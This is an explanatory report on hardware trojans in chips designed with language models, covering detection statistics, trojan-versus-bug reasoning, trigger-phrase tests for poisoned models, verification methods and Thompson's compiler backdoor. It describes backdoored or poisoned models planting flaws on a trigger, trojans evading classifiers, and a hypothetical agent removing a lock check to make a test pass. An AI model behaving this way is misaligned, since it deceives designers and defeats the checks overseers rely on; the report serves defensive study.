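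Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* notes that the same team designed, planted and found the trojan, so the demonstration shows that the workflow runs but not how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. VeriChat's answers to general questions also need checking, since an expert who reviewed 40 answers blind judged 87.73% of the factual claims correct.

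A contest can have one group plant trojans and another look for them. The 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) planned one for students as part of a workshop on language models and security. NDSS Symposium's *Call for Competition Challenges* invited outsiders to submit netlists containing trojans. Teams of two or three would then have four hours to find as many trojans as possible in circuits of increasing difficulty, using a commercial model and a design tool. The event page, NDSS Symposium's *Workshop on LLM Assisted Security and Trust Exploration (LAST-X) 2026*, lists no winners or scores. Like the HOST contest, this one had no clean circuits, and the announced rules set no penalty for wrong claims.

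### When almost every module is clean

False alarms matter so much because trojans are presumably rare. Let p be the share of modules that contain a trojan, r the detector's recall, and f the share of clean modules that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose one module in 1,000 contains a trojan, and a detector is right 97% of the time on both trojaned and clean modules. In 1,000 modules, it raises 0.97 true alarms on average and 0.03 × 999, or about 30, false ones. Only about 3% of its alarms are real. The same detector looks very different when trojans are common:

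| Modules with a trojan | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 80% (as in TrojanLoC's data) | 99% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true rate, and it could be far lower, since there has been no confirmed attack of this kind on model-written hardware.

A detector like this would still save work, because an engineer would have to read about 31 modules instead of 1,000. At the 20 minutes per report that Collini and colleagues assumed for MARVEL, that would take about ten hours. The engineer would also have to recognise the trojan among the 31 and decide whether odd logic was deliberate.

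If one in 1,000 modules contains a trojan, at least half of a detector's alarms will be real only if it wrongly flags no more than about 0.1% of clean modules. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to test about 3,000 clean modules, even if the detector raised no false alarms. That is more than three times as many as TrojanLoC's test set contained.

Running a different detector on the flagged modules could help. If it were also 97% accurate and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 0.9 false alarms would remain for every 0.94 true ones. But both detectors are likely to wrongly flag the same trojan-free code, such as a long address comparison, so the real gain would be smaller.

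The calculation also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Knechtel and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which generated trojans evaded learned classifiers in 83% of trials. If a detector caught only the remaining 17% and still flagged 3% of clean modules, about one alarm in 180 would be real. A module that passed the scan would have a 0.09% chance of containing a trojan, slightly below the 0.1% chance before the scan.

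## Can a deliberate trojan be told from an ordinary bug?

When a detector flags a module, an engineer still has to work out why the odd logic is there, because the circuit doesn't show whether it was deliberate. It may be a mistake. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (Ah-kiow and Tan, 2024) lists misread specifications, wrong assumptions and typing errors among the ways that designers introduce security bugs.

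### Definitions by intent and by structure

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (Haider, Jin and van Dijk, 2016) defines a trojan partly by structure, as malicious extra circuitry that the design doesn't need to meet its specification. It calls a loophole that needs no extra circuitry an "exploit".

Structure alone can't distinguish a trojan from a bug. An insider who deletes a lock check adds no circuitry, so the result is an exploit rather than a trojan, even though the insider meant harm. Conversely, logic that clears old messages from an AES block counts as extra if the specification doesn't require it, but it is protective. The definition of a trojan therefore still depends on the word "malicious". The terms also overlap. *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) describes a class of "bug-based" trojans, which change a circuit's normal function, and MITRE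 files embedded malicious code and undocumented features under the same parent entry.

*Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, sorts suspicious flaws in software and hardware into three groups. An intentional backdoor has an explicit path from the trigger to the payload, as when a program compares a password with a fixed secret. A deniable backdoor looks like a bug, but other evidence suggests that somebody intended it. An accidental vulnerability shows no sign of intent. Thomas and Francillon conclude that nobody can tell a deniable backdoor from an accidental vulnerability on technical grounds alone.

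Treating every explicit path as intentional is reasonable when a person wrote the code, because people rarely type a comparison with a secret constant by accident. But a language model might copy such a comparison from its training data without anyone intending it. If the model was poisoned, the intent belongs to whoever wrote the poisoned examples, and the designer may not know about it.

### When the answer matters

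Finite State, a firmware security company, argues in *Vulnerability or Backdoor?* that the distinction doesn't matter. That is mostly true for the immediate repair, since an engineer restores a missing lock check the same way whether the omission was deliberate or accidental.

However, the search for further flaws depends on whether the first was deliberate. After a bug, the company would look where the same mistake would be easy to make, such as other registers with a second interface. A saboteur may have planted unrelated flaws anywhere, so after finding a trojan the company would have to re-examine everything the same person, supplier or model produced. It would also stop using a poisoned model, but it could keep one that made an ordinary mistake and improve its instructions and checks.

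Legal responsibility can differ too, because sabotage may be a crime, while a mistake is more likely to lead to a contract dispute. Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers often explain backdoors as leftover debugging features. They examined eleven real backdoors, found an explicit path in each, and argue that the people who built them should be held accountable.

### Two flaws in one register

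The register described earlier, which software can write only once but a DMA transfer can also reach, could have either of two flaws. The DMA path might never check the lock, or it might skip the check only when the incoming data equals one particular 32-bit value that the specification doesn't mention.

A flaw is evidence of a trojan to the extent that it is more likely under sabotage than under accident:

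odds after = odds before × P(flaw | sabotage) / P(flaw | accident)

The missing check is weak evidence of sabotage. Even with functional feedback, the models in HardSecBench missed 58.5% of security requirements on average. If honest designs omit this check about as often and a saboteur would always omit it, its absence multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1/0.585, or about 1.7, which would raise odds of 1 in 1,000 to 1.7 in 1,000.

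The unexplained constant could be much stronger evidence. Suppose half of all trojans contain such a comparison, but only one honest module in 10,000 does. The factor is then 5,000, and the same starting odds become five to one in favour of a trojan. If leftover debugging code raises the rate in honest modules to one in 500, the factor drops to 250 and the odds become four to one against.

These shares and the starting figure are only illustrations. For software, GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) found explicitly malicious behaviour in 17% of 521 sampled security advisories, mostly from one package collection. That share is weak evidence about chips, and it leaves out any backdoor that passed as an ordinary mistake.

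### Evidence and innocent explanations

An engineer who finds the constant should first check whether it has a use. Designers commonly include undocumented bits that disable features, to isolate faults and debug the chip, according to CVE Find's *CWE-1242 Detail* (2020), a copy of a MITRE entry. A real debugging feature probably has a name or a test that uses it, or a colleague remembers it. It can still be a weakness, and in the text reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-1242*, MITRE strongly discourages such bits in released products.

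Logic that the specification doesn't call for is weaker evidence of a deliberate trojan in a model's work than in a person's, because models add features nobody requested. In the repair experiments, Microsoft Copilot added unneeded privilege checks to modules. An extra status register is therefore unremarkable, but one connected to an encryption key deserves more attention.

It also helps to ask who could benefit from the payload. A leak through a status light is useful to someone who can both watch the light and produce the trigger. But such a leak can also be accidental, because a model can copy a key-exposing debugging output from a design in its training data. Knechtel and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuned models reproduced whole encryption accelerators they had been trained on. An engineer can search public code for the constant or the surrounding lines. A match would show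 where the logic came from but not whether someone planted it, because an attacker can also publish code to poison a dataset.

It is hard to tell from a flaw's size or location whether it was deliberate, because ordinary mistakes can also be small and occur in encryption blocks. Ah-kiow and Tan studied 170 bugs that OpenTitan's developers had reported, and judged 52.9% of them to be security bugs. About a third of all the fixes changed ten lines or fewer, and encryption blocks had the most security bugs.

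Records of prompts and edits can be better evidence because they show when the flaw appeared and what happened just before. Thomas and Francillon suggest asking whether a change had a legitimate reason, and cite a 2003 attempt to plant a backdoor in Linux, where the version history identified the insertion. Suppose an agent's log shows the lock check in one revision but not in the next. If a functional test failed in between, the agent probably removed the check to make the test pass. If a person asked for the removal, investigators can ask that person why. If the model was poisoned, the log is less helpful because it shows an ordinary request followed by a flawed answer.

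### Trojans modelled on ordinary weaknesses

Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *CITADEL*, built 15 trojans in five designs, with effects that match eight weaknesses in the CWE catalogue. Three of those weaknesses, CWE-226, CWE-1262 and CWE-1300, are on MITRE's 2025 list of the most important hardware weaknesses. As in the GHOST study, the assumed attacker is a dishonest company that integrates other firms' blocks. GPT-5 ranks the weaknesses that suit a design, a person picks one and a signal to attack, and GPT-5 writes the change.

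All 15 trojans compiled, survived synthesis and worked when the researchers activated them with hand-written tests. None interfered with normal operation in up to 100,000 random tests. That is a modest number of tests, which would take about one second at the simulation speed Itoh and Kadomoto reached if each test lasted one clock cycle. The trigger in the published AES example depends on 16 bits of the message and key, and on the block being idle. In 100,000 complete encryptions with random data, those bits would have a 78% chance of matching the trigger at least once, so the random tests were probably shorter than full encryptions. Thangellamudi and colleagues also claim that their trojans evade existing detectors, but report no results from running a detector.

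CWE numbers don't help distinguish such trojans from bugs, because they classify the weakness and not its cause. When the AES trojan activates, the block keeps the previous message instead of loading the new one. An engineer who saw only this would reasonably suspect a control error. The comparison that triggers it is harder to explain as a bug, because an encryption block has no obvious reason to behave differently for a few particular values.

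An attacker could avoid that clue by leaving out a protection instead of adding a trigger. But the flaw would then always be present, so a security test could find it and any other attacker could use it.

### Testing a suspected model

The same flaw may recur whenever a request contains a particular phrase. A company can test for this by asking the model for the same module many times, with and without the phrase, and comparing how often the flaw appears. It also needs to try a harmless phrase in the same place, because any change of wording can affect the output. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reviews evidence that wording can also affect how secure the output is.

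Suppose a company suspects the word "robust" and requests the write-once register 200 times in each of three ways. The counts here are invented:

| Request | DMA path never checks the lock | Unexplained constant |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 118 (59%) | 0 |
| With "tidy" | 122 (61%) | 0 |
| With "robust" | 134 (67%) | 9 (4.5%) |

For the missing check, the company can compare the "robust" and "tidy" groups with

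z = (p₁ − p₀) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

where p₁ and p₀ are the two rates, p is the rate in both groups together, and n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. Here z is 0.06/0.048, or 1.25. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five, so the result shows very little.

The formula is unreliable when one count is zero, but a simple calculation works for the constant. If the word made no difference, each of the nine designs would be equally likely to fall in either group. The chance of all nine landing in the same group would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 256. Nine cases of a flaw that never appears in the other group are therefore better evidence than 12 extra cases of a common one. The company would need about 350 designs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%.

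The test shows that the phrase affects the output, but not that anyone tampered with the model. In *Poison with Style*, a model poisoned to write one type of vulnerability did so for 90.9% of triggered prompts and 5.8% of others, compared with 3.4% for the original model. But *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) reports a gap almost as large without any poisoning. DeepSeek-Coder's base model wrote vulnerable code 87.7% of the time when its context contained an insecure instruction and 4.7% on ordinary tasks. A trigger is suspicious only if its meaning doesn't explain the flaw.

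Information stored in a model's memory can have the same effect. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) reports 17 prompts for which ChatGPT wrote safe code until an insecure preference was planted in its memory, and 14 such prompts for Gemini. The company should therefore start every request in a fresh session without stored memory, and whoever checks the designs shouldn't know which request produced them.

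The company also has to know which phrase to test. If it kept the request that produced the flaw, it can remove parts of the request one at a time and see when the flaw stops appearing.

### A real phrase effect, in software

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a large test of this kind. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, 50 programming tasks, combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, and ran each combination five times. Without a description, 19% of the answers were vulnerable, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%.

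Each description had 250 answers, so the formula above gives a z of about 2.2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons. The Tibet result is therefore weak by itself, but it is more convincing alongside CrowdStrike's finding that several politically sensitive descriptions, including ones that mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, made the code significantly less secure.

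CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow official political values may have taught it negative associations with those words, which affected the code it writes. If so, a phrase can reliably make a model's code worse even if nobody planted a backdoor.

### Has a model planted a chip flaw unprompted?

The studies that count flaws in model-written chip code, including HardSecBench and SecRTL-Gen, don't report a model planting a flaw on its own initiative. They weren't designed to look for this, but missing instructions explain many of the flaws they found.

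CrowdStrike's result is the closest case, although it concerns software and probably wasn't deliberate. Researchers could run a similar experiment on chips by giving a model the same specification for different named customers and comparing how often the designs pass security tests. A difference would need an explanation, because the customer's name doesn't change what the circuit should do.

The model's written reasoning might not give that explanation. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of those cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, but it then replied that it couldn't help.

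## What checks could justify trust in a chip that few people have read?

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably explain its designs, so a company has to check the design itself before trusting it. Those checks matter more as agents do more of the work, because a design can now reach layout without a person reading the code.

### What agents build, and which checks their developers report

In industry, AI mostly handles well-defined parts of chip design. DSO.ai, a tool from the design-software company Synopsys, has been used in more than 100 production tape-outs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. The tool searches for better settings for existing design software and doesn't write RTL code.

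OpenAI has gone further with Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out and that its models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom contributed connectivity and other expertise. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* that the models shrank components engineers had already optimised. OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover how engineers verified the chip or which model-written parts they reviewed.

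Researchers have given agents whole chip designs to work on. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes four designs by a newer version of Verkor's agent, including an AES block and VerTQ, a language-model accelerator that the agent designed in 80 hours. *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Berkeley in which agents improved BOOM, an open-source out-of-order processor that people had developed for more than a decade. In under a month, the agents made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. Hsu, an unaffiliated researcher, used an agent on one workstation to take small RISC-V processors to layout.

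| Design | Main functional checks |
|---|---|
| Verkor's first processor | Test programs, compared with the Spike simulator |
| Verkor's AES block | Official test cases and about 100,000 random ones, compared with a Python cryptography library |
| VerTQ | A small language model's 36 layers, run on a context of only 64 tokens |
| Verkor's floating-point adder | 918,000 test cases, compared with a Python number library |
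| BLOOM, the improved BOOM | Benchmark programs totalling more than 30 trillion instructions, run on FPGAs |
| Hsu's processors | Instruction traces, and simulation of the gates after routing |

None of the checks in the table is a security test. Verkor's request for the AES block specified that only throughput mattered and didn't mention side channels or clearing the key. Running 100,000 random tests would also be unlikely to activate a trojan with a 64-bit trigger.

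BLOOM's test is far larger. The agents' routine tests covered fewer than four billion instructions, and the full run of 30 trillion exposed a few complex bugs that people had to help fix. But those 30 trillion instructions come from ordinary programs, which don't try to read another program's secrets. The agents also added prefetchers and several predictors, which make the processor's timing depend on what programs did earlier. Spectre attacks exploit this kind of behaviour, and Cui and colleagues describe no test for it.

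Other projects keep an engineer involved throughout. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes a process in which agents break a processor into parts and write the code and tests, while engineers guide them, especially during debugging and synthesis.

### Assertions from the weakness catalogue

An assertion can check for a missing protection directly, but someone has to think of writing it. Tan and Sturton (2026), in *CHARGE*, use the CWE catalogue in place of the security specification that most designs lack. An engineer chooses a module and a weakness, and a language model then works in three steps. For CWE-226, secrets left in a reused resource, the steps are:

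1. The model lists the relevant signals. It starts with a broad parent entry, about controlling a resource throughout its lifetime, and works down to CWE-226.
2. It answers a prepared question, such as "when should these signals be cleared?", in plain English.
3. It turns the answers into assertions by filling in a template.

A formal tool then searches for a violation. The hierarchy in step 1 helps because a flawed module has no code for clearing the secret, so a model that looks only for signals that need clearing may overlook the register. The model can still list the register under the broad entry because the module reads and writes it.

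CHARGE's assertions exposed 27 of 42 known bugs in three Hack@DAC designs. GPT-4.1 found 11 of the 14 bugs in the 2021 design when used with CHARGE's method, but only one when simply asked for assertions. CHARGE also exposed a bug missing from the organisers' list, in which an AES block keeps its old key through a reset and can then encrypt with it. Most of the bugs it missed were in modules of more than 800 lines.

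Some assertions pass without checking anything. For example, "if the lock is on, the value doesn't change" passes if a bug prevents the lock from ever turning on. CHARGE therefore also uses the formal tool to check whether each assertion's condition can occur. For 22 of GPT-4.1's 282 usable assertions, the condition could not occur.

People also write faulty assertions. Tan and Sturton compared their results with 48 properties that engineers had written for the same contest designs. Four of these didn't catch the bug they were meant to catch, and a fifth was wrong. Three more were faulty, two because they checked for an effect at the wrong clock tick, and CHARGE produced correct versions of all three. In total, about one in six of the engineers' properties was faulty.

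CHARGE covers 64 of the 110 hardware weaknesses, including seven of the eleven on MITRE's 2025 list. It misses voltage and clock disturbances, power leaks, and the two weaknesses that involve abandoned instructions and shared prediction records. Noninterference, which compares two runs, doesn't fit CHARGE's templates. Tan and Sturton don't count how many assertions failed on sound code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,291 assertions for ten modules, so even a low rate of false alarms would create a lot of work.

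### Proofs about the code and the gates

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Vulnerabilities Difficult To Detect In Verification Flow*, David Landoll of Siemens EDA calls formal verification the only tool that can show a problem is absent, but says it can't analyse a design of billions of gates at once. For such designs, engineers can use a structural analysis that looks for unexpected connections to a protected block, such as a root of trust.

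Proofs also depend on assumptions about the inputs. The register from the start of this report accepts new data if `lock` and `write` are on in the same tick. An engineer who tells the tool that this never happens can prove that turning on `lock` protects the value. The proof is valid, but the chip is still vulnerable if boot software turns on both signals in the same tick.

Equivalence checking uses formal methods more narrowly, to check whether the netlist does the same thing as the RTL code. The tool matches each register in the code with its counterpart in the netlist, then proves that both compute the same next value from the same inputs and stored bits. Each proof involves only the logic between registers, so the method works on much larger designs than a proof about behaviour over many clock cycles.

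Equivalence checking can catch a synthesis error, or a trojan that someone added to the netlist. It can also check a component that a model has shrunk, as OpenAI's models did, by comparing it with the older version. But if the RTL code has no lock check, a netlist without one is equivalent and will pass.

Equivalent circuits can also leak differently. In a masked design, the secret bit a exists only as two random shares, a₀ and a₁. Suppose a circuit replaces the old mask with a new random bit r by computing

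(a₀ ⊕ r) ⊕ a₁

A synthesis tool may regroup this as

(a₀ ⊕ a₁) ⊕ r

The two expressions always give the same result, so the equivalence check passes. But the bracketed part of the second expression equals the secret, a, so a wire inside the chip now carries the secret itself.

### Sign-off and tests on finished chips

Companies organise these checks into stages, such as the specification, RTL code, netlist and layout, and require certain evidence before the project moves on. Sign-off is useful because it ties that evidence to one exact version of the design, though it adds no proof of its own.

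A security proof no longer applies once the design is revised, so a company has to repeat every check on the final version. This matters more with agents because they change designs so easily. Krishna and colleagues call a last-minute RTL change the most expensive and painful part of chip design for people, but their agent revises its design after seeing timing results from the layout.

Results from one manufacturing process may not hold for another. BLOOM's slowest path was 21% shorter than the original's in the open 130-nanometre process that guided the agents, but about 14% longer in a commercial 16-nanometre process. Confidentiality agreements prevent researchers from showing agents the details of advanced processes.

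Factories test finished chips for manufacturing defects. The expected results come from the netlist, so a chip with a trojan in its netlist passes if the factory built the trojan correctly. Engineers can run other tests at full speed, but random inputs would still almost never hit a 64-bit trigger. They can also measure real power use, which simulations only estimate. All of these checks come after tape-out, when a fix is expensive.

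### When one model writes the design and the checks

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose a model designs a register on the mistaken assumption that the write-once lock applies only to the processor and not to DMA transfers. Under the same assumption, it writes a testbench that treats successful DMA writes as correct and an assertion that covers only processor writes. Both checks pass because they share the design's mistake. A poisoned model could fail in the same way if the prompt trigger appears in the specification, since the trigger would be in its input when it writes the design, the tests and the properties.

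CHARGE gives a real example from a contest design whose state machine was missing a transition. GPT-4.1 read the faulty code, treated the missing transition as forbidden, and wrote assertions that the faulty design satisfied. Tan and Sturton attribute two other missed bugs to the same cause, although their prompts told the model to use the code only for context.

Human teams have this problem too. Landoll says designers often rely on their own interpretation of a vague specification, and verification engineers then test against their own. The usual remedy is to separate the roles. Tim Schneider of Arteris, a chip-technology company, recalls guidance from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that the people who verify a design shouldn't be the ones who built it. Landoll suggests having two people cross-check each other's security analysis, but says this doubles the cost.

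Review by a second model costs much less than review by a second engineer, but its hallucinated bug reports still take up people's time. Itoh and Kadomoto sometimes had GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinate and review work that a Qwen model carried out. The coordinating model also wrote each task and the conditions for accepting it, so any misunderstanding it wrote into the task would affect both models.

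The value of an extra reviewer depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, three reviewers all miss the same flaw 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot that covers 10% of all flaws. Each reviewer then misses about 11% of the remaining flaws independently. With c for the size of the blind spot and x for the miss rate outside it, the chance that all n reviewers miss a flaw is

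c + (1 − c) · xⁿ

| Reviewers | All miss, independent errors | All miss, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring the share of missed flaws below 10%, because they all have the same blind spot. Adding a much weaker reviewer, who misses half of all flaws but doesn't share that blind spot, would cut the share from 10.1% to about 5%.

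In the CHARGE results, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each missed three of the 14 bugs in the 2021 design, but not the same three. Together they found 13, two more than any one model found alone. All three missed the state machine with the missing transition. If their errors were independent, they would still all miss at least one of the same bugs about 13% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a common blind spot. The models also used the same method, which may have caused some of the overlap.

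Checks that come from outside the model are less likely to repeat its mistakes. The Python cryptography library that tested Verkor's AES block didn't come from the agent, so it wouldn't repeat the agent's misreading of the standard. In the BLOOM project, the agents couldn't access or change the environment that judged their designs, so they couldn't weaken the tests. Security checks could use a list of required protections, like OpenTitan's countermeasure records, that people wrote before the agent started.

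### Thompson's compiler

Every one of these checks relies on software that could itself be faulty or malicious. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the problem in 1984, in a lecture called *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run, and the C compiler was itself written in C. The attack he described has three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that handles logins.
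2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes to the result.
3. Compile this version once, then restore the original source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the login program or the compiler finds nothing wrong. But the installed compiler adds the backdoor to every new login program it compiles, and it adds the code that inserts the backdoor to every new compiler. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code that you didn't entirely create yourself.

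Chip design depends on many software tools that engineers have to trust. BOOM's engineers write in Chisel, and other software generates the Verilog from it, so even someone who reads the Chisel code carefully hasn't read the Verilog. A malicious synthesis tool could remove a lock check from the netlist. An equivalence checker from a different company would probably catch this, but the engineers then have to trust the checker. Some formal tools write out each step of a proof so that a much smaller program can check it, which reduces how much engineers have to trust the tool itself.

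Agents write tools that nobody else has examined. BLOOM's agents wrote their own models of parts of the processor in almost every round, an approach Cui and colleagues call frail. Verkor's first agent wrote scripts to search the simulation records for bugs. A mistake in such a script could hide a flaw in the design.

A language model also resembles Thompson's compiler, because examining what went into it doesn't reveal everything it will do. Even a model with clean training data can contain a backdoor if someone has edited its weights, as in the Lazarus attack. If a company trains its next model on designs written by a poisoned one, the new model may learn to write the same flaw.

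### More evidence for more critical chips

No company can apply every check to every chip. In the Oxford study *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examine attacks from design through manufacturing and find that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend layers of defence, with the strongest assurance for chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. They also propose neutral third parties to verify chips, and ways for companies to share evidence without revealing trade secrets.

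To cooperate on governing AI, rival countries must each trust hardware that the other may have designed or made. A rival government is unlikely to accept evidence from a design company's own agent, so outside verification matters most in this case.

The following tiers illustrate how the principle could apply to designs by agents. They are not Ilhan and colleagues' own.

| Chip | Evidence before release |
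|---|---|
| Prototype on an FPGA, which engineers can reconfigure | Functional tests and automatic scans for suspicious code |
| Ordinary consumer chip | The above, plus security assertions, equivalence checking, and human review of the blocks that hold secrets or control access |
| Root of trust, or a processor that many customers share | The above, plus human review of all the code, an outside attack team, and leakage measurements on finished chips |

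Market pressure alone may not produce such tiers. Landoll says commercial companies worry mainly about accidental vulnerabilities and tend to pay for a trusted supply chain only when a customer demands it. He compares guarding against deliberate sabotage to insuring a house against alien attack, because buyers consider the risk so small. Mike Borza of Synopsys recommends red teams, which attack a company's own products to find weaknesses, but says the expense deters some companies.

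### Should a person have to read the design?

Supporters of automated checking say it can cover far more than people can. William Wang, chief executive of the AI company ChipAgents, says agents can scan for side-channel leaks and backdoors while a design is still RTL code. He has a commercial interest in the claim and presents agents as an addition to human verification. Zang and colleagues argue that an agent's unreliability matters less than critics think, because the model only proposes solutions and deterministic tools decide whether they pass. That works well for layout rules, because the factory supplies the full list, but nobody has a full list of what a secure chip must not do.

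Human verification is also weak in some respects. About one in six of the human-written properties in the CHARGE comparison was faulty, and Landoll says many bugs reach products because rushed teams didn't use techniques the industry has had for 20 years. An agent could apply those techniques to every module. If companies used the time saved for more checking, automated verification could well make ordinary chips safer than they are now.

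Many of the people who build these systems still want experts involved. Krishna and colleagues wrote in their first report that it would "remain critical" for experienced architects to guide agents like theirs. Sagar Karandikar, who worked on BLOOM, told Tom's Hardware that an earlier Berkeley project still needed a lot of human guidance. Both were concerned with the quality of the design, and neither proposed requiring a person to read the code before tape-out.

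The argument for such a rule is that a person is less likely than a second model to share the first model's training data, and so less likely to miss the same flaws or take part in sabotage. The cost would be small for an important chip. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one engineer could read CVA6's 28,559 lines in about 143 hours, which would cost about $14,300 at $100 an hour. Krishna and colleagues put a set of manufacturing masks for a leading-edge process at more than $30 million. The engineer couldn't read every revision, because a round of changes to BLOOM took only 41 hours, but could read the final version.

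It is less clear whether the engineer would find anything. The studies of model-written trojans didn't test whether human reviewers could find them, and a reviewer may also overlook a missing protection. Omissions are easier to notice in the instructions. Verkor's request for VerTQ told the agent not to implement any error handling. A reviewer could question that sentence in a minute, but might never notice from the code alone that the error handling was missing.
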